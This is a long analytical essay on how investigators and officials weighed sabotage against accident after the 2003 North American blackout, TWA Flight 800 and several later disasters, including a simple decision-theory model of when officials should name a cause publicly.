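The task force published an interim report on 19 November 2003 and a final one on 5 April 2004. Between the two reports, investigators also found that northern Ohio had for several years lacked enough reactive power, which grids need to keep their voltage steady, and that the regional reliability council had missed this. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S.-Canada Task Force Presents Final Report on Blackout of August 2003* (2004), the final report also identified seven violations of NERC's voluntary standards.

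### Looking for a worm, an intruder or a saboteur

Investigators had good reason to take suspicions about the Blaster worm seriously, because in January 2003 another worm, Slammer, had disabled monitoring computers at an idle FirstEnergy nuclear plant. NERC found that Slammer had also blocked commands that other utilities used to operate their equipment.

The security group used a Homeland Security study that modelled the Blaster worm's spread across the internet and compared it with the blackout. The group concluded that no worm or virus had significantly affected the generation or delivery of power. Even if such a comparison shows that the worm's spread did not match the pattern of failures, it cannot prove that a particular computer was uninfected, so the group also asked software makers about known flaws in their products. Some of its members also took part in interviews with FirstEnergy's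 operators in October.

The search for an intruder was less thorough. A hacker who breaks into a control system may leave traces in its logs or in those of routers, firewalls and intrusion detectors. The group decided it did not need to analyse any of these logs, because it already had interviews, telephone transcripts, intelligence reports and the engineers' findings. This was the weakest part of its work, especially given what it found at the companies. Some controlled access to their systems loosely and were slow to install security updates, and some had technical staff who could not perform a forensic examination of their own control systems. These companies might well have missed any traces an intruder left.

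The physical security team visited control centres and asked about locks, cameras, alarms and access to computer rooms. It found no evidence that an outsider or an employee had breached them. But good locks are weak evidence that no insider was involved, because an employee who is allowed into the room doesn't need to break in. The team also learned that some companies let non-essential staff near sensitive computers and did not always escort them, and that some contractors had weaker background checks than regular employees.

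Sabotage of the power lines and plants themselves was outside the group's remit. The group offered to investigate any such incident, but none came to its attention. It relied largely on incident reports, intelligence and the electrical investigation, which were still good evidence on whether sabotage had occurred. Nobody had reported suspicious activity near the lines or plants, and natural events had caused the damage to the few damaged lines. Investigators had also gone to the places where lines failed and found trees there, whereas a saboteur who cut a line would have left damage.

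### The al-Qaeda claim

On 18 August *Al-Hayat* published extracts from a claim of responsibility that had circulated online in the name of the Abu Hafs brigades. In it, the group claimed to have "hit two main power plants" on Osama bin Laden's orders. It described the harm to the American economy but did not explain how it had carried out the attack.

The security group rejected the claim because investigators had found no deliberate damage to any power plant and the statement gave no detail that only an attacker would have known. On 4 September Larry Mefford, who ran the FBI's counterterrorism programme, told Congress that the claim appeared to be "no more than wishful thinking". The FBI could not confirm that the group behind the claim existed.

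In late July, however, the American and Canadian governments had warned energy companies that al-Qaeda might attack power plants on the east coast that summer. On the day of the blackout, the FBI told CNN that it knew of no warning. It may have meant that it had no specific warning, which was true as far as the security group could establish. The group described the July information as general, and it concerned attacks with explosives. The July warning was a good reason to investigate, but it did little to support the claim because nothing had exploded.

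### The alarm software

Sabotage was hardest to rule out in the failure of the alarm software. The software stopped working 51 minutes before the first line failed and left the operators unaware of what was happening, as an attacker would have wanted. An investigator can tell from a burnt tree what happened to the line above it, but a program may fail in the same way whether a hacker or a programming error is responsible.

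In the final report, the security group wrote that a software failure "not linked to malicious activity may have significantly contributed" to the blackout. It had consulted the software's maker, GE, which had since told its customers how to deal with the fault. GE would probably rather have blamed hackers than its own product, so its readiness to treat the problem as a defect is fairly good evidence that it was one. Engineers from the electric system group also examined how FirstEnergy's control system had performed, although they were not primarily looking for an intruder.

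The timing also counts against a planned attack. Someone who disabled the alarms to cause a blackout would have needed several lines to fail before the operators noticed, and had no obvious way to make the lines sag into trees. An intruder who crashed the software by accident while doing something else is harder to rule out. The group's definition of a "malicious cyber event" did not cover such an intruder, because it required tampering meant to disrupt the systems that control and support the power supply.

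### How certain was the conclusion?

The task force wrote in its interim report that its "analysis to date" provided "no evidence that malicious actors are responsible for, or contributed to, the outage", according to a news story reposted by the mailing list Information Security News. When Abraham presented the findings, he said that the group had found "no evidence to date" of terrorism or sabotage.

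The wording of the final report varies from page to page:

- The security group found "no evidence that malicious actors caused or contributed to the power outage".
- Its data gave "sufficient certainty to exclude the probability" that a malicious cyber event had directly caused the blackout or significantly contributed to it.
- A deliberate attack "cannot be ruled out entirely", although the available information did not support any claim of one.
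- In the chapter on recommendations, the task force stated that the blackout "was not caused by malicious acts".

Excluding an attack requires evidence that it did not happen, not just a lack of evidence that it did, since the investigator may not have looked very hard. Between its two reports, the working group analysed its earlier interviews further and consulted the industry again, but collected no new data. It is therefore unclear what justified the move from "no evidence to date" to "sufficient certainty".

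The stronger wording is reasonable for the blackout as a whole. The trees, the line failures and the computer model explained how it started and spread, so a saboteur could only have disabled the alarms. The group had only interviews and the maker's account to rule that out, so it could properly conclude only that there was "no evidence" of it.

### One investigation for both explanations

Unlike the 2000 law on air crashes, the 2003 arrangement gave neither kind of investigator priority. The two governments had a single task force consider both attack and accident. The FBI had members on the security group but did not control the evidence, and the engineers did not have to wait for it to finish. Companies sent their records to one database at NERC's headquarters in Princeton, New Jersey, and did not have to send them separately to the Energy Department. One agency could not have withheld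 a report from another, as happened with the ATF report on TWA 800, without breaking up the joint investigation.

The security group found no crime, so this arrangement never faced its hardest test. If the group had found an intruder in FirstEnergy's computers, the FBI would have wanted search warrants, secrecy and a chain of custody for the machines. But the task force had no criminal powers, and investigators from the electricity industry had worked with the shared data. The two countries would have had to decide whether the FBI should take over and whether the engineers could keep their access to the evidence. A joint body avoids the need for a handoff only while the cause is unknown or if it turns out to be an accident.

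The task force also relied heavily on the industry it was investigating. The modelling team started from data supplied by FirstEnergy. NERC, which organised much of the technical work, got its $13 million annual budget from regional councils that power companies funded through dues. The task force complained that this funding compromised NERC's independence. Industry staff also helped with the analysis, which the NTSB does not allow. But the investigators checked what they were told against telephone recordings and automatic measurements, and they put much of the blame on FirstEnergy. A larger problem was that companies had never recorded some of the data, and the task force admitted that parts of the cascade might never be fully explained.

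The task force also lacked the NTSB's independence, because it consisted of ministers and regulators who oversaw the power system. The chairmen of the two nuclear regulators led the working group on nuclear plants, and its members included the chief executive of Bruce Power, an Ontario company whose reactors the group was examining. The group concluded that the Canadian plants had neither triggered nor spread the blackout, and it rejected complaints that they had taken too long to restart. It may well have been right, but the same findings would have been more convincing from an independent body.

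The security group had a similar problem. Homeland Security's analysts and Bush had dismissed the idea of an attack on the first day, and Liscouski, a department official, then helped lead the inquiry into whether they had been right. Nothing suggests that he influenced the result, and his Canadian co-chairman and the state officials had no reason to protect the department's reputation. But a finding of sabotage would have embarrassed Bush, who had ordered the investigation.

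The task force criticised its members' agencies, at least indirectly. After finding that MISO had lacked some of the necessary equipment and skills, it advised FERC not to let new regional grid operators start work until they had them. It was less receptive to people who blamed the blackout on governments' decision to open electricity markets to competition. It stood by its account of the causes but recommended an independent study of the question. The U.S. Department of Energy's *What Happened?*, a list of follow-up documents, includes a report on the subject and workshops held in both countries in September 2005.

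The task force was temporary, so its members had to wait until after the blackout to agree on a plan, recruit investigators and arrange for data to be preserved. They recommended that Canada, Mexico and the United States set up a permanent framework specifying when to open an investigation, who should take part and which agencies could order companies to keep their records. Some members took the idea from NASA, which had made such an arrangement after losing the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 and used it immediately when it lost *Columbia* in February 2003.

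### What became of the recommendations

The final report made 46 recommendations. The most important was that Congress make NERC's reliability standards mandatory, with penalties for companies that broke them. Experts had investigated every major North American blackout since 1965, and several causes of this one were strikingly similar to those they had found before. The task force concluded that companies had not done enough to follow the advice from those investigations, though it acknowledged that New York had carried out all 100 recommendations made after its 1977 blackout.

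Thirteen recommendations concerned security, and many of them addressed weaknesses that had limited the security group's investigation. The task force recommended that companies improve their ability to examine their computers after a failure, detect intruders, control access to sensitive equipment and check contractors' backgrounds. It also recommended making cyber security rules compulsory, along with the other standards. NERC had issued a temporary cyber security standard on 13 August 2003, the day before the blackout.

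NERC had already ordered FirstEnergy to correct its failings by 30 June 2004, and to be able to shed 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron within ten minutes. FERC issued a new reliability policy nine days after the final report. The two governments extended the task force's mandate to monitor progress. *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004), a statement on the blackout's first anniversary, described wide-ranging work by agencies, NERC and the industry, with major challenges remaining.

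Congress made reliability standards enforceable in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007. FERC approved mandatory cyber security standards in January 2008, more than four years after the blackout.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force published its last assessment, the *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations*, in 2006. It reported substantial progress, but its verdicts need to be read with some care. It counted a recommendation that required continuing effort as implemented once the responsible organisation had made substantial progress, adopted a plan with a timetable and come under continuing oversight. It was stricter about reliability standards, which counted only after regulators had approved them, and several of the recommendations addressed to NERC were still incomplete for that reason.

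That report ended the task force's mandate. By then the two governments had created a Bilateral Electric Reliability Oversight Group. The officials who submitted the report described the group as a forum for cross-border matters and did not say it would investigate future blackouts.

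## Missile and cover-up theories about TWA Flight 800, 1996 to 2026

When the blackout task force closed in 2006, people had been arguing for ten years about whether a missile had destroyed TWA Flight 800, and some still are. Some who believe in a missile blame a U.S. Navy exercise that went wrong and others blame terrorists, but most think the government hid the truth.

### The first theories

In November 1996, Pierre Salinger held a press conference in Cannes and said that the Navy had shot the aircraft down by accident. He said he had proof, a document from someone in French intelligence. CNN soon found that the document was an email by Richard Russell, a retired airline pilot, and had been on the internet for at least six weeks. The email was worthless as evidence, but the Navy theory reached a wide audience because Salinger was well known. He had been President Kennedy's press secretary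 and had covered the Pan Am 103 bombing for ABC News.

The journalist James Sanders had samples of fabric from the aircraft's seats. Terrell Stacey, a TWA pilot who represented the airline in the investigation, had taken them out of the hangar after noticing a reddish-brown substance on some seats. Sanders proposed in a 1997 book that a missile had destroyed the aircraft, and newspaper articles based on his information called the substance rocket fuel. The NTSB found that it was consistent with the glue used in the seats, and NASA's tests supported this finding, though Sanders disputed them. Prosecutors charged Stacey, Sanders and Sanders's wife, a TWA flight attendant, with theft. Stacey pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, and a court convicted the couple in 1999 and put them on probation. The FBI had distrusted the party system, and a party's representative had now removed evidence, though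 he did so to support the missile theory. Because the couple were prosecuted, their lawyer could also present them as people punished for exposing a cover-up.

In July 1998 William Donaldson, a retired Navy commander, published a report arguing that two missiles had been fired from the sea, probably by terrorists. He claimed that a mechanical fault had never caused kerosene vapour to explode on a Boeing airliner in flight. The NTSB later listed 25 other fuel tank explosions and fires, including a 1963 explosion that killed 81 people when lightning struck a Boeing 707 over Maryland. Lightning is not a mechanical fault, so that case doesn't strictly refute Donaldson, but it shows that vapour in a Boeing's fuel tank can destroy the aircraft if ignited.

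Some doubters had worked on the investigation. The machinists' union, which was a party to it, told the Board that the tank had exploded because the aircraft was already breaking up, and that the cause was unknown.

### The 2013 petition

Thomas Stalcup, a physicist who had campaigned on the case since 1997, asked the Board to reconsider its findings in 2002, and the Board refused a year later. In June 2013 he tried again as part of the TWA 800 Project, which included former investigators and relatives of the victims. Its members included Henry Hughes, who had testified in 1999 about the FBI's handling of evidence at Calverton, and the Board addressed its reply to him. In a documentary broadcast that July, which Stalcup co-produced and narrated, Hughes said that a bomb or a missile had destroyed the aircraft.

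The petition had 1,552 signatures, according to the aviation magazine Flying. The NTSB assigned it to staff who had not worked on the original investigation. These staff met the group's representatives in January 2014 and heard from an eyewitness. The NTSB denied the petition in full on 2 July.

### The radar and the metal

The petitioners' most technical argument was that radars had tracked debris between a third and half a nautical mile south of the explosion about 8.5 seconds after it happened. To travel that far, the debris would have had to fly sideways at an average of roughly 160 to 245 miles an hour. Light debris slows quickly in air, so it would have had to start much faster. The petitioners thought a fuel vapour explosion was too weak to do this and would push debris mostly forwards.

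The NTSB replied that the radar could not measure positions that finely. Until the explosion, the aircraft's transponder sent the radars a signal that identified it. Afterwards they picked up only echoes, which can come from anything that reflects radio waves, and nobody can tell whether two successive echoes came from the same piece. The petitioners had also mistaken the smallest step in angle that the radar could record for its accuracy, so they assumed an error of 0.044 degrees either way, when for echoes it was at least 0.35 degrees. Even while the aircraft was intact, some radars had placed it up to half a nautical mile from where the radar at Long Island MacArthur Airport did, which is as far as the debris had supposedly flown.

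This last comparison is less fair than it looks, because some of the disagreement between radars may come from fixed errors at each site, which would largely cancel out between two readings from the same radar. But the petitioners were comparing a transponder reading with echoes received through a separate antenna, so they could not count on the errors cancelling. The Board's answer is enough to reject their calculation, but the data are also too poor to prove that nothing flew south at high speed.

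The petitioners pointed to "spike-tooth" fractures, which the Board's own structures group had linked to a high-energy event. Barry Shabel, a retired metallurgist who advised the FBI, had told the Board's hearing in December 1997 that he had found 117 of them, about 90 on stray pieces from various places. He would have expected a bomb or warhead to produce a cluster of them. Such a blast also drives fast fragments into an aircraft's skin, and investigators found no sign of that. Only two pieces of the earliest debris to fall had these fractures, and both came from the centre fuel tank.

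The petitioners wanted the Board to calculate how much energy it took to cause the fractures. The Board declined, and given Shabel's testimony, it had little reason to agree. Together with the other wreckage evidence, his testimony convincingly rebuts the claim that a missile or bomb started the break-up.

### The streaks of light

The petitioners' 20 additional FBI summaries barely changed the proportion of witnesses who saw a light rise from the surface. The petitioners also accused the head of the NTSB's witness group of misdescribing an important account, that of witness 649, at the August 2000 meeting where the NTSB adopted its report. He had said the witness saw everything between two flagpoles, while the petitioners said the witness had mentioned only one telephone pole. The NTSB found an FBI drawing, made when agents took the witness back to where he had stood, that shows two telephone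 poles with a bracket between them. The group's head was therefore right that there were two poles, though they were not flagpoles. The two sides also gave different compass bearings for what the witness saw, and the petitioners did not document theirs.

The Board conceded that the accounts of a vertical streak, or of one starting at the surface, "cannot be readily explained", so there is still no specific explanation for what some witnesses saw. In one of the new summaries, a man told the FBI that he might have photographed a ball of light. The Board thought he might be a witness whose pictures had turned out to show a lamp on the ground. It asked the FBI for any photographs the bureau held but denied the petition before getting an answer, though waiting would have done little harm.

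### The handling of evidence

The Board conceded more about how investigators had handled the evidence. The petitioners alleged that a coordinator had changed the recorded positions of wreckage without telling the investigator responsible. The Board confirmed that staff had changed positions, usually without involving that investigator. It said they were correcting errors in a database of more than 4,600 items, using sonar records, video and divers' logs, and that several people took part in each change. This is a good explanation, though an audit cannot recover positions that were never properly recorded.

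The petitioners also claimed about 100 or more positive tests for explosives. The FBI's report listed three, from more than 115 pieces tested. In an FAA experiment, explosive traces on aircraft parts became undetectable after two days in seawater. Most of the wreckage was under water for longer, so the three traces may have come from military ships, vehicles or boots during the recovery. The petitioners said the dog-training exercise had not taken place on this aircraft, but the Board had never concluded that the traces came from that exercise. If seawater removes residue so quickly, the negative tests are weak evidence against a bomb, and the case against one depends on the lack of blast damage.

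The Board called the petitioners "technically correct" that its investigation should have had priority over the FBI's. It agreed that its investigators could not at first interview witnesses or read the FBI's summaries, and that this had caused problems. But it thought the FBI's influence was understandable, given the Bureau's size and the widespread suspicion of an attack.

The Board's reply also confirms that the NTSB and FBI signed a new agreement in 2005, after Congress ordered them to revise the one from 1977. The new agreement makes the NTSB the "presumptive lead investigative agency" immediately after an accident. While the NTSB keeps priority, the FBI must coordinate its work, including interviews, with the NTSB's investigator-in-charge in advance.

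In 1997 the Suffolk County medical examiner said he would leave the victims' manner of death as "pending" until the cause of the crash was official. The petitioners complained that it was still pending in 2013, and the Board replied that only the county could change it. The more important unresolved question was the ignition source, which the Board still could not identify with certainty. This is a gap in its account of the accident but not evidence of a missile.

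### Lawsuits and the lost reconstruction

Critics of the investigation have also sued for government records. In April 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that the FBI had searched reasonably for documents that some of the families had requested. The families had received nearly 600 pages during almost six years of litigation, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *No additional TWA Flight 800 records will be released* (2006). Later that year another court ordered the NTSB and the CIA to give Ray Lahr, a retired airline pilot, some of the documents he had requested about the aircraft's climb after the explosion.

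Stalcup spent ten years on a records lawsuit, and in April 2021 he presented the results to relatives of several victims. In June 2022 the relatives sued the United States and two weapons makers, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin. They allege that a stray missile from a Navy test hit the aircraft. They cite the firing of at least one missile with a live warhead in May 1996, and radar tapes that they say show an object heading straight for Flight 800. The May firing does not show that a missile was in the air on 17 July, so the tapes matter more. The NTSB had found no missile track in the radar data it studied, and experts for both sides would have to examine the tapes before a court could rely on them.

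A claim against the United States normally has to be presented within two years, but these relatives waited 25. They had already sued Boeing and TWA and settled. In September 2023 Judge Kelley (2023), in *Memorandum and Order on Motions to Dismiss*, provisionally accepted their explanation for the delay, which helped the lawsuit continue. The judge reasoned that government agencies had dismissed the missile theory so firmly, including through the CIA's film, that the relatives could reasonably have stopped looking for another cause.

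Kelley decided only that the case should move to another court instead of ending. A judge has to assume at that stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling was not a finding that a missile hit the aircraft. The case was still open in April 2026. In *What We Now KNOW About TWA Flight 800*, Cashill, who has supported the missile theory for decades, calls it perhaps the most promising development in the case.

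The NTSB stopped using its reconstruction of the aircraft in 2021 and has since scrapped it. The photographs and laboratory reports are still in the public docket, but experts on either side can no longer examine the rebuilt section. This is a loss for the official account, which relies most on the physical wreckage.

More than 100 relatives from around the world gathered on Long Island for the thirtieth anniversary in July 2026 (Grasso, 2026, *3 decades after TWA Flight 800 disaster, families gather on Long Island*). The New York press was still divided. Newsday's editorial *Honor TWA Flight 800 victims with the truth* (2026) presented the crash as an example of how grief, fear and distrust can turn an accident into conspiracy theories. Davey's *Still Looking for Answers on the 30th Anniversary* (2026), in The Village Voice, went back to the eyewitnesses.

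### Did the agencies' dispute feed the theories?

Secrecy did not start the missile theory. Russell's email was circulating by late September 1996, before ATF wrote its report and well before the CIA made its film. The public did not hear Hughes's account of the hangar until 1999. But by September 1996 people had heard about the streaks of light and the explosive residue, and knew that the FBI was looking for a missile. Some theory would probably have appeared even if the agencies had cooperated better. American Airlines 587 attracted theories too, although the NTSB led that investigation from the first day.

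The agencies' conduct probably did more to keep the theory going. Hughes, an investigator who had seen parts disappear, had some reason to distrust a conclusion based on what was left, though nothing he complained of in 1999 was evidence of a missile. When he joined the petition, the theory gained an advocate who, unlike Salinger, knew the wreckage. The petition's complaint about access to witnesses was also largely true, and the relatives repeat it in their lawsuit. People who learn that the FBI kept the NTSB away from witnesses may be more willing to believe that it also hid a missile.

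Some experimental evidence supports this. *Classified or Coverup?* (Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments on how blacked-out passages in official documents affect belief in a conspiracy over TWA 800. The plans were registered in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. Dartmouth (2016), the researchers' university, said the results showed that heavily redacted documents may fuel such beliefs instead of debunking them. The researchers also measured participants' general tendency to believe conspiracy theories, for example by asking them to rate on a six-point scale whether politics is ultimately a struggle between good and evil. The experiments are relevant to the FBI's practice of redacting the witness documents it released, but they cannot show how many people would have believed in a missile if the FBI had been open from the start.

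In 1998 only about half of Americans accepted that a mechanical fault had caused the crash. Some of the others may have been undecided rather than convinced of a missile, since the NTSB did not reach its finding until 2000. The rhetorician Shane Miller attributed the theories' wide acceptance to the lack of solid evidence about what had ignited the fuel. Better cooperation between the agencies might not have supplied that evidence.

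The official explanation is also harder to remember than the missile theory, and two accounts misstated what the Board found. *NTSB stands by original investigation in TWA flight 800 explosion* (Lowy, 2014), an Associated Press report on the petition, attributed the explosion to "an oxygen buildup" in the tank, and Kelley called the government's explanation an "engine malfunction".

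## What early public attribution costs: Madrid 2004 to the Iberian blackout of 2025

If the FBI had announced in August 1996 that a bomb had destroyed TWA Flight 800, as William Tobin feared it would, the theories about the crash would probably have been even harder to dispel. An official who speaks in the first hours after a disaster can call it an attack, call it an accident, or say that nobody knows yet. Any of these statements can do harm, and how much depends on the true cause. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a simple way to compare them.

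### A model of the choice

Suppose the official thinks the probability of an attack is *p*, so the probability of an accident is 1 − *p*. A correct statement has a loss of zero. The table lists the other losses, each with a letter and an invented number for a worked example.

| Statement | Loss if it was an attack | Loss if it was an accident |
|---|---|---|
| "Attack" | 0 | *F* = 100 |
| "Accident" | *M* = 60 | 0 |
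| "Not yet known" | *U* = 10 | *V* = 5 |

The expected loss of a statement is the average of its two losses, weighted by how likely each cause is:

- "Attack": (1 − *p*) × *F*
- "Accident": *p* × *M*
- "Not yet known": *p* × *U* + (1 − *p*) × *V*

If the official had to choose between "attack" and "accident", "attack" would be the better choice whenever *p* was above *F* / (*F* + *M*). With the invented numbers, that threshold is 62.5 per cent. If both mistakes were equally bad, it would be 50 per cent.

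The official can also wait and say "not yet known". "Accident" has a lower expected loss than waiting when *pM* < *pU* + (1 − *p*)*V*, or *p* < *V* / (*V* + *M* − *U*), and "attack" does when *p* > (*F* − *V*) / (*F* − *V* + *U*). In the example these thresholds are about 9 and 90 per cent, so the official should say "not yet known" when the chance of an attack is between them. At 30 per cent, the expected loss is 70 for "attack", 18 for "accident" and 6.5 for "not yet known".

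In this model, waiting does less harm than a mistake, but it is still not always the best choice. "Not yet known" is the best answer over some range of *p* only if *U*/*M* + *V*/*F* is less than 1. If waiting did half as much harm as the corresponding mistake in both cases, the range would disappear. The range also narrows over time, because the harm from waiting grows. If *U* rose to 30 and *V* to 20, the thresholds would be 40 and 73 per cent. By then, though, investigators should have found evidence that moves *p* towards one end.

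### Why the losses are unequal

An official who wrongly calls an event an attack can do great harm because people act on the claim. A government may retaliate against a group or country that did nothing, the police may arrest an innocent person, and frightened crowds may hurt people. The risk is greater if the official names a culprit.

Wrongly calling an attack an accident can leave the attackers free to escape or strike again, but this depends as much on what the police do as on what officials say. The mistake mainly damages trust if guards stay in place, as they did in New York in 2003, and detectives keep working, but it may lead to deaths if the police stand down.

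Waiting to name a cause leaves room for rumour and less careful speakers, as the story of lightning at Niagara showed in 2003. It may also deprive people of a warning after an attack, or keep them needlessly frightened after an accident.

Some of these losses fall on people other than the speaker. A minister facing an election, or a government that depends on tourists, may lose most from the statement that would serve the public best. Officials can use the model to find the statement with the lowest expected loss, but somebody has to decide whose losses to count.

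### What a retraction leaves behind

Psychologists have found that a false claim can still influence people after it has been corrected, which makes it risky for officials to guess at a cause in public. They call this influence the continued influence effect. In an experiment that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did so less often when the messages gave them another cause.

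In a 2020 meta-analysis, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled the results of many experiments and found that, on average, corrections did not entirely remove the effect of misinformation. Corrections worked less well if the false claim had come from a credible source, if people had heard it repeatedly, or if time had passed before the correction. All three are likely when a minister makes a mistake on the first evening. Corrections worked better when they came from whoever had made the false claim, which is an argument for officials retracting their own statements instead of leaving it to another agency's spokesman.

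The finding about alternative explanations suggests that a false "attack" is harder to retract than a false "accident". Officials who change "accident" to "attack" can usually point to a bomb or a suspect, but those who withdraw "attack" may have no other explanation to offer, since finding the fault can take months or years, as it did with TWA 800. However, most of these experiments used short texts about events in which readers had no stake, and the average effect left after a correction was small. The results support a larger value for *F* but don't show how large it should be.

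### Madrid, March 2004

On the morning of 11 March 2004, three days before Spain's general election, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Nobody doubted that this was an attack, so the government could blame the Basque separatist group ETA, blame Islamist militants, or wait. Within hours the interior minister, Ángel Acebes, said he had no doubt that ETA was responsible.

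ETA was a reasonable first suspect. It had killed hundreds of people, and the police had recently stopped it from bringing explosives into Madrid. But if the government thought on that first morning that ETA was 80 per cent likely to be responsible, the invented losses give an expected loss of 20 for naming ETA and 9 for waiting. The evidence against ETA being involved then grew quickly. The same day, the police found a van containing detonators and a tape of Koranic verses, and on 13 March they arrested several suspects with no connection to ETA. The government still treated ETA as its main suspect for most of that time.

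The government's interests differed from the public's. It had been tough on ETA and had supported the invasion of Iraq, which most Spaniards opposed, so voters were likely to judge it more kindly if ETA had planted the bombs than if Islamists had. Ministers may have believed what suited them rather than lied, but because of this conflict of interest, they should not have been the only people deciding when to name a culprit.

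The conservative government lost the election to the Socialists, who had trailed in most polls. Montalvo (2011), in *Voting after the Bombings*, tried to measure how much the bombings affected the result. Studies based on post-election surveys had reached contradictory conclusions, so he used Spaniards living abroad, who had voted before the attack, as a control group. His difference-in-differences method compares the change in their votes since earlier elections with the change in votes inside Spain. If the two groups' votes would otherwise have changed in parallel, the gap between the changes is the effect of the attack. He concluded that the effect was large.

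That assumption may not hold, because people living abroad may respond differently to a campaign. The study also can't isolate how much blaming ETA hurt the government, because voters inside Spain had experienced the bombing, the accusation and the arrests, while the control group had voted before all of them. *War, Terrorism and Elections*, an analysis from the Spanish think tank Elcano, attributed the result to an existing desire for change, the war in Iraq and the attacks together. It estimated that the attacks led 1.7 million people to vote who had not planned to. It considered all three causes necessary, and found that the manipulation of information, by the government and against it, only reinforced them. So the false attribution probably hurt the government, but these studies do not show that it decided the election.

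The accusation also spread abroad before anyone could correct it. On the day of the bombings, the UN Security Council, of which Spain was then a member, passed a resolution naming ETA as the perpetrator. The resolution still names ETA, although Spain could change its own account later.

### Metrojet Flight 9268, 2015

Egypt made nearly the opposite choice. On 31 October 2015 a Russian Airbus flying from the resort of Sharm el-Sheikh to St Petersburg broke up over Sinai, killing all 224 people on board. The local branch of Islamic State said it had smuggled explosives onto the aircraft.

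Russia at first hesitated to blame terrorism, but on 17 November it concluded that a bomb containing up to 2.2 pounds of TNT had destroyed the aircraft, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Egypt still won't say that ISIS bombed Russian plane*, and the American and British governments also thought a terrorist attack likely. Egypt led the safety investigation. Its chief investigator, Ayman el-Muqadam, said four weeks after Russia's announcement that his committee had "so far not found anything indicating any illegal intervention or terrorist action", as quoted in DW's *Egypt says no 'terrorist action' in plane crash* (2015).

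El-Muqadam's statement sounds like a cautious version of "not yet known". A safety committee may properly reach its own conclusion instead of repeating another country's, and his may not have had the evidence that Russia's security service had. But by mid-December the words "so far" gave people very little information, because other governments had publicly given their reasons for suspecting a bomb and el-Muqadam, at least as reported, did not explain why his committee disagreed.

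Egypt had a strong interest in not finding a bomb, because a bomb would mean its airport security had failed. But staying silent about one did not protect its tourist trade. Within days of the crash, and before naming a cause, Russia stopped all its flights to and from Egypt, and Britain suspended its links with Sharm el-Sheikh, according to Middle East Eye's *Egypt*. *Egypt's Aviation Security since the Metrojet Bombing* (Gold, 2016) argued that tourists were staying away because they feared another attack, not because the cause was unknown to them. If that was right, Egypt could have gained more from admitting the likely weakness at its airport and showing how it had fixed it.

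The flight bans also show that a government can act on a suspicion before making a public attribution. If a bomb might have passed through an airport, stopping flights from there makes sense at a far lower probability of attack than announcing a bombing would. Such precautions make it less risky to wait for an answer.

The two countries were slow to agree on the evidence. On 1 September 2016, ten months after the crash, the Investigative Committee of the Russian Federation (2016) announced that it had signed a memorandum with Egypt's prosecutors on the criminal investigation. The committee, which was investigating the crash as a terrorist attack, said that the international commission had begun to produce pieces of the aircraft only after Russian investigators insisted. This is Russia's account, but if it is accurate, the disagreement also delayed access to wreckage that both countries needed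 to test their claims.

### The Heathrow fire, March 2025

At 11.21 p.m. on 20 March 2025 a transformer failed and caught fire at an electricity substation in west London. The fire cut power to 71,655 customers and part of Heathrow, and the airport closed. Western governments were worried about Russian sabotage in Europe, and on the day of the closure an academic quoted by LBC argued that people had to consider whether Russian military intelligence might be responsible. Ed Miliband, the energy secretary, had already told the same radio station that there was "no suggestion of foul play". He cited a conversation with the head of National Grid, which had an interest in the answer because its subsidiary owned the transformer.

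The Metropolitan Police put their Counter Terrorism Command in charge of investigating the fire that closed Heathrow, and said they had no indication of foul play but kept "an open mind", according to RTHK's *Counter-terror police probe fire that closed Heathrow* (2025). In a fuller statement that day, *Update on police response to fire in Hayes*, they said they were not treating the fire as suspicious and that the command was leading because of the substation's location, the damage to critical national infrastructure and the command's specialist skills.

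This explanation addressed a problem from the 2001 crash of Flight 587, when reporters treated the choice of lead agency as a statement about the cause. The London police put counter-terrorism officers in charge while telling the public that they did not suspect an attack. The two messages were awkward together, and City AM's headline, *Heathrow fire ‘not believed suspicious’ but under Met counter-terror probe*, included both. The headline was accurate, which officials usually can't expect of coverage on the first day.

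On 25 March the Metropolitan Police announced that they had found "no evidence to suggest that the incident was suspicious in nature" and no longer considered the fire a potentially criminal matter. Their statement, *Police update on investigation into fire at Hayes electricity sub-station*, added that they would consider any new evidence. The investigation went back to the London Fire Brigade, according to ABC News' *Heathrow defends response as questions grow about length of closure*. This return took less than a week in London, while the American law of 2000 has no procedure for one.

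The cause was unknown when the police stepped back, and it was still unknown six weeks later, according to *National Energy System Operator publishes interim findings from the review* (2025), a statement by NESO, the body that balances Britain's electricity supply. NESO's full review, *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), published on 30 June, traced the fire to a bushing, an insulated connection that carries high-voltage current into the transformer. Moisture had most likely got in and caused a short circuit, and sparks then ignited the transformer's oil. An oil sample taken in July 2018 had shown a moisture level that, under the owner's guidance, meant a fault was imminent and the bushing needed replacing. Nobody acted on it, and in 2022 the owner postponed basic maintenance on the transformer.

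"Not suspicious" therefore addressed only the question of sabotage. On 2 July the energy regulator, Ofgem (2025), attributed the fire to a preventable technical fault and opened an enforcement investigation into the company. If the police had called the fire an accident in March, the public might reasonably have thought that nobody was to blame.

In terms of the model, the police made it easier to say that the cause was not yet known. They told people what they had found so far and acted as if the less likely explanation might be true. They would have had little to retract if someone had later found evidence of tampering. But the early evidence pointed in the right direction, so this case is an easier test than one in which the first signs are misleading.

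### The Iberian blackout, April 2025

Five weeks later, at 12.33 p.m. on 28 April, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. That evening the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said that the grid had lost 15 gigawatts of generation, equal to about 60 per cent of demand, in five seconds. He said that specialists did not yet know why and that the government was not ruling out any hypothesis. The transcript, La Moncloa's *Declaración del presidente del Gobierno tras la segunda reunión del Consejo* (2025), shows that he spent most of the speech on what people needed to know that night, including how much power had been restored, which trains were still stranded and whether schools would open. Officials who cannot explain the cause can still reduce the harm from waiting by giving people this kind of information.

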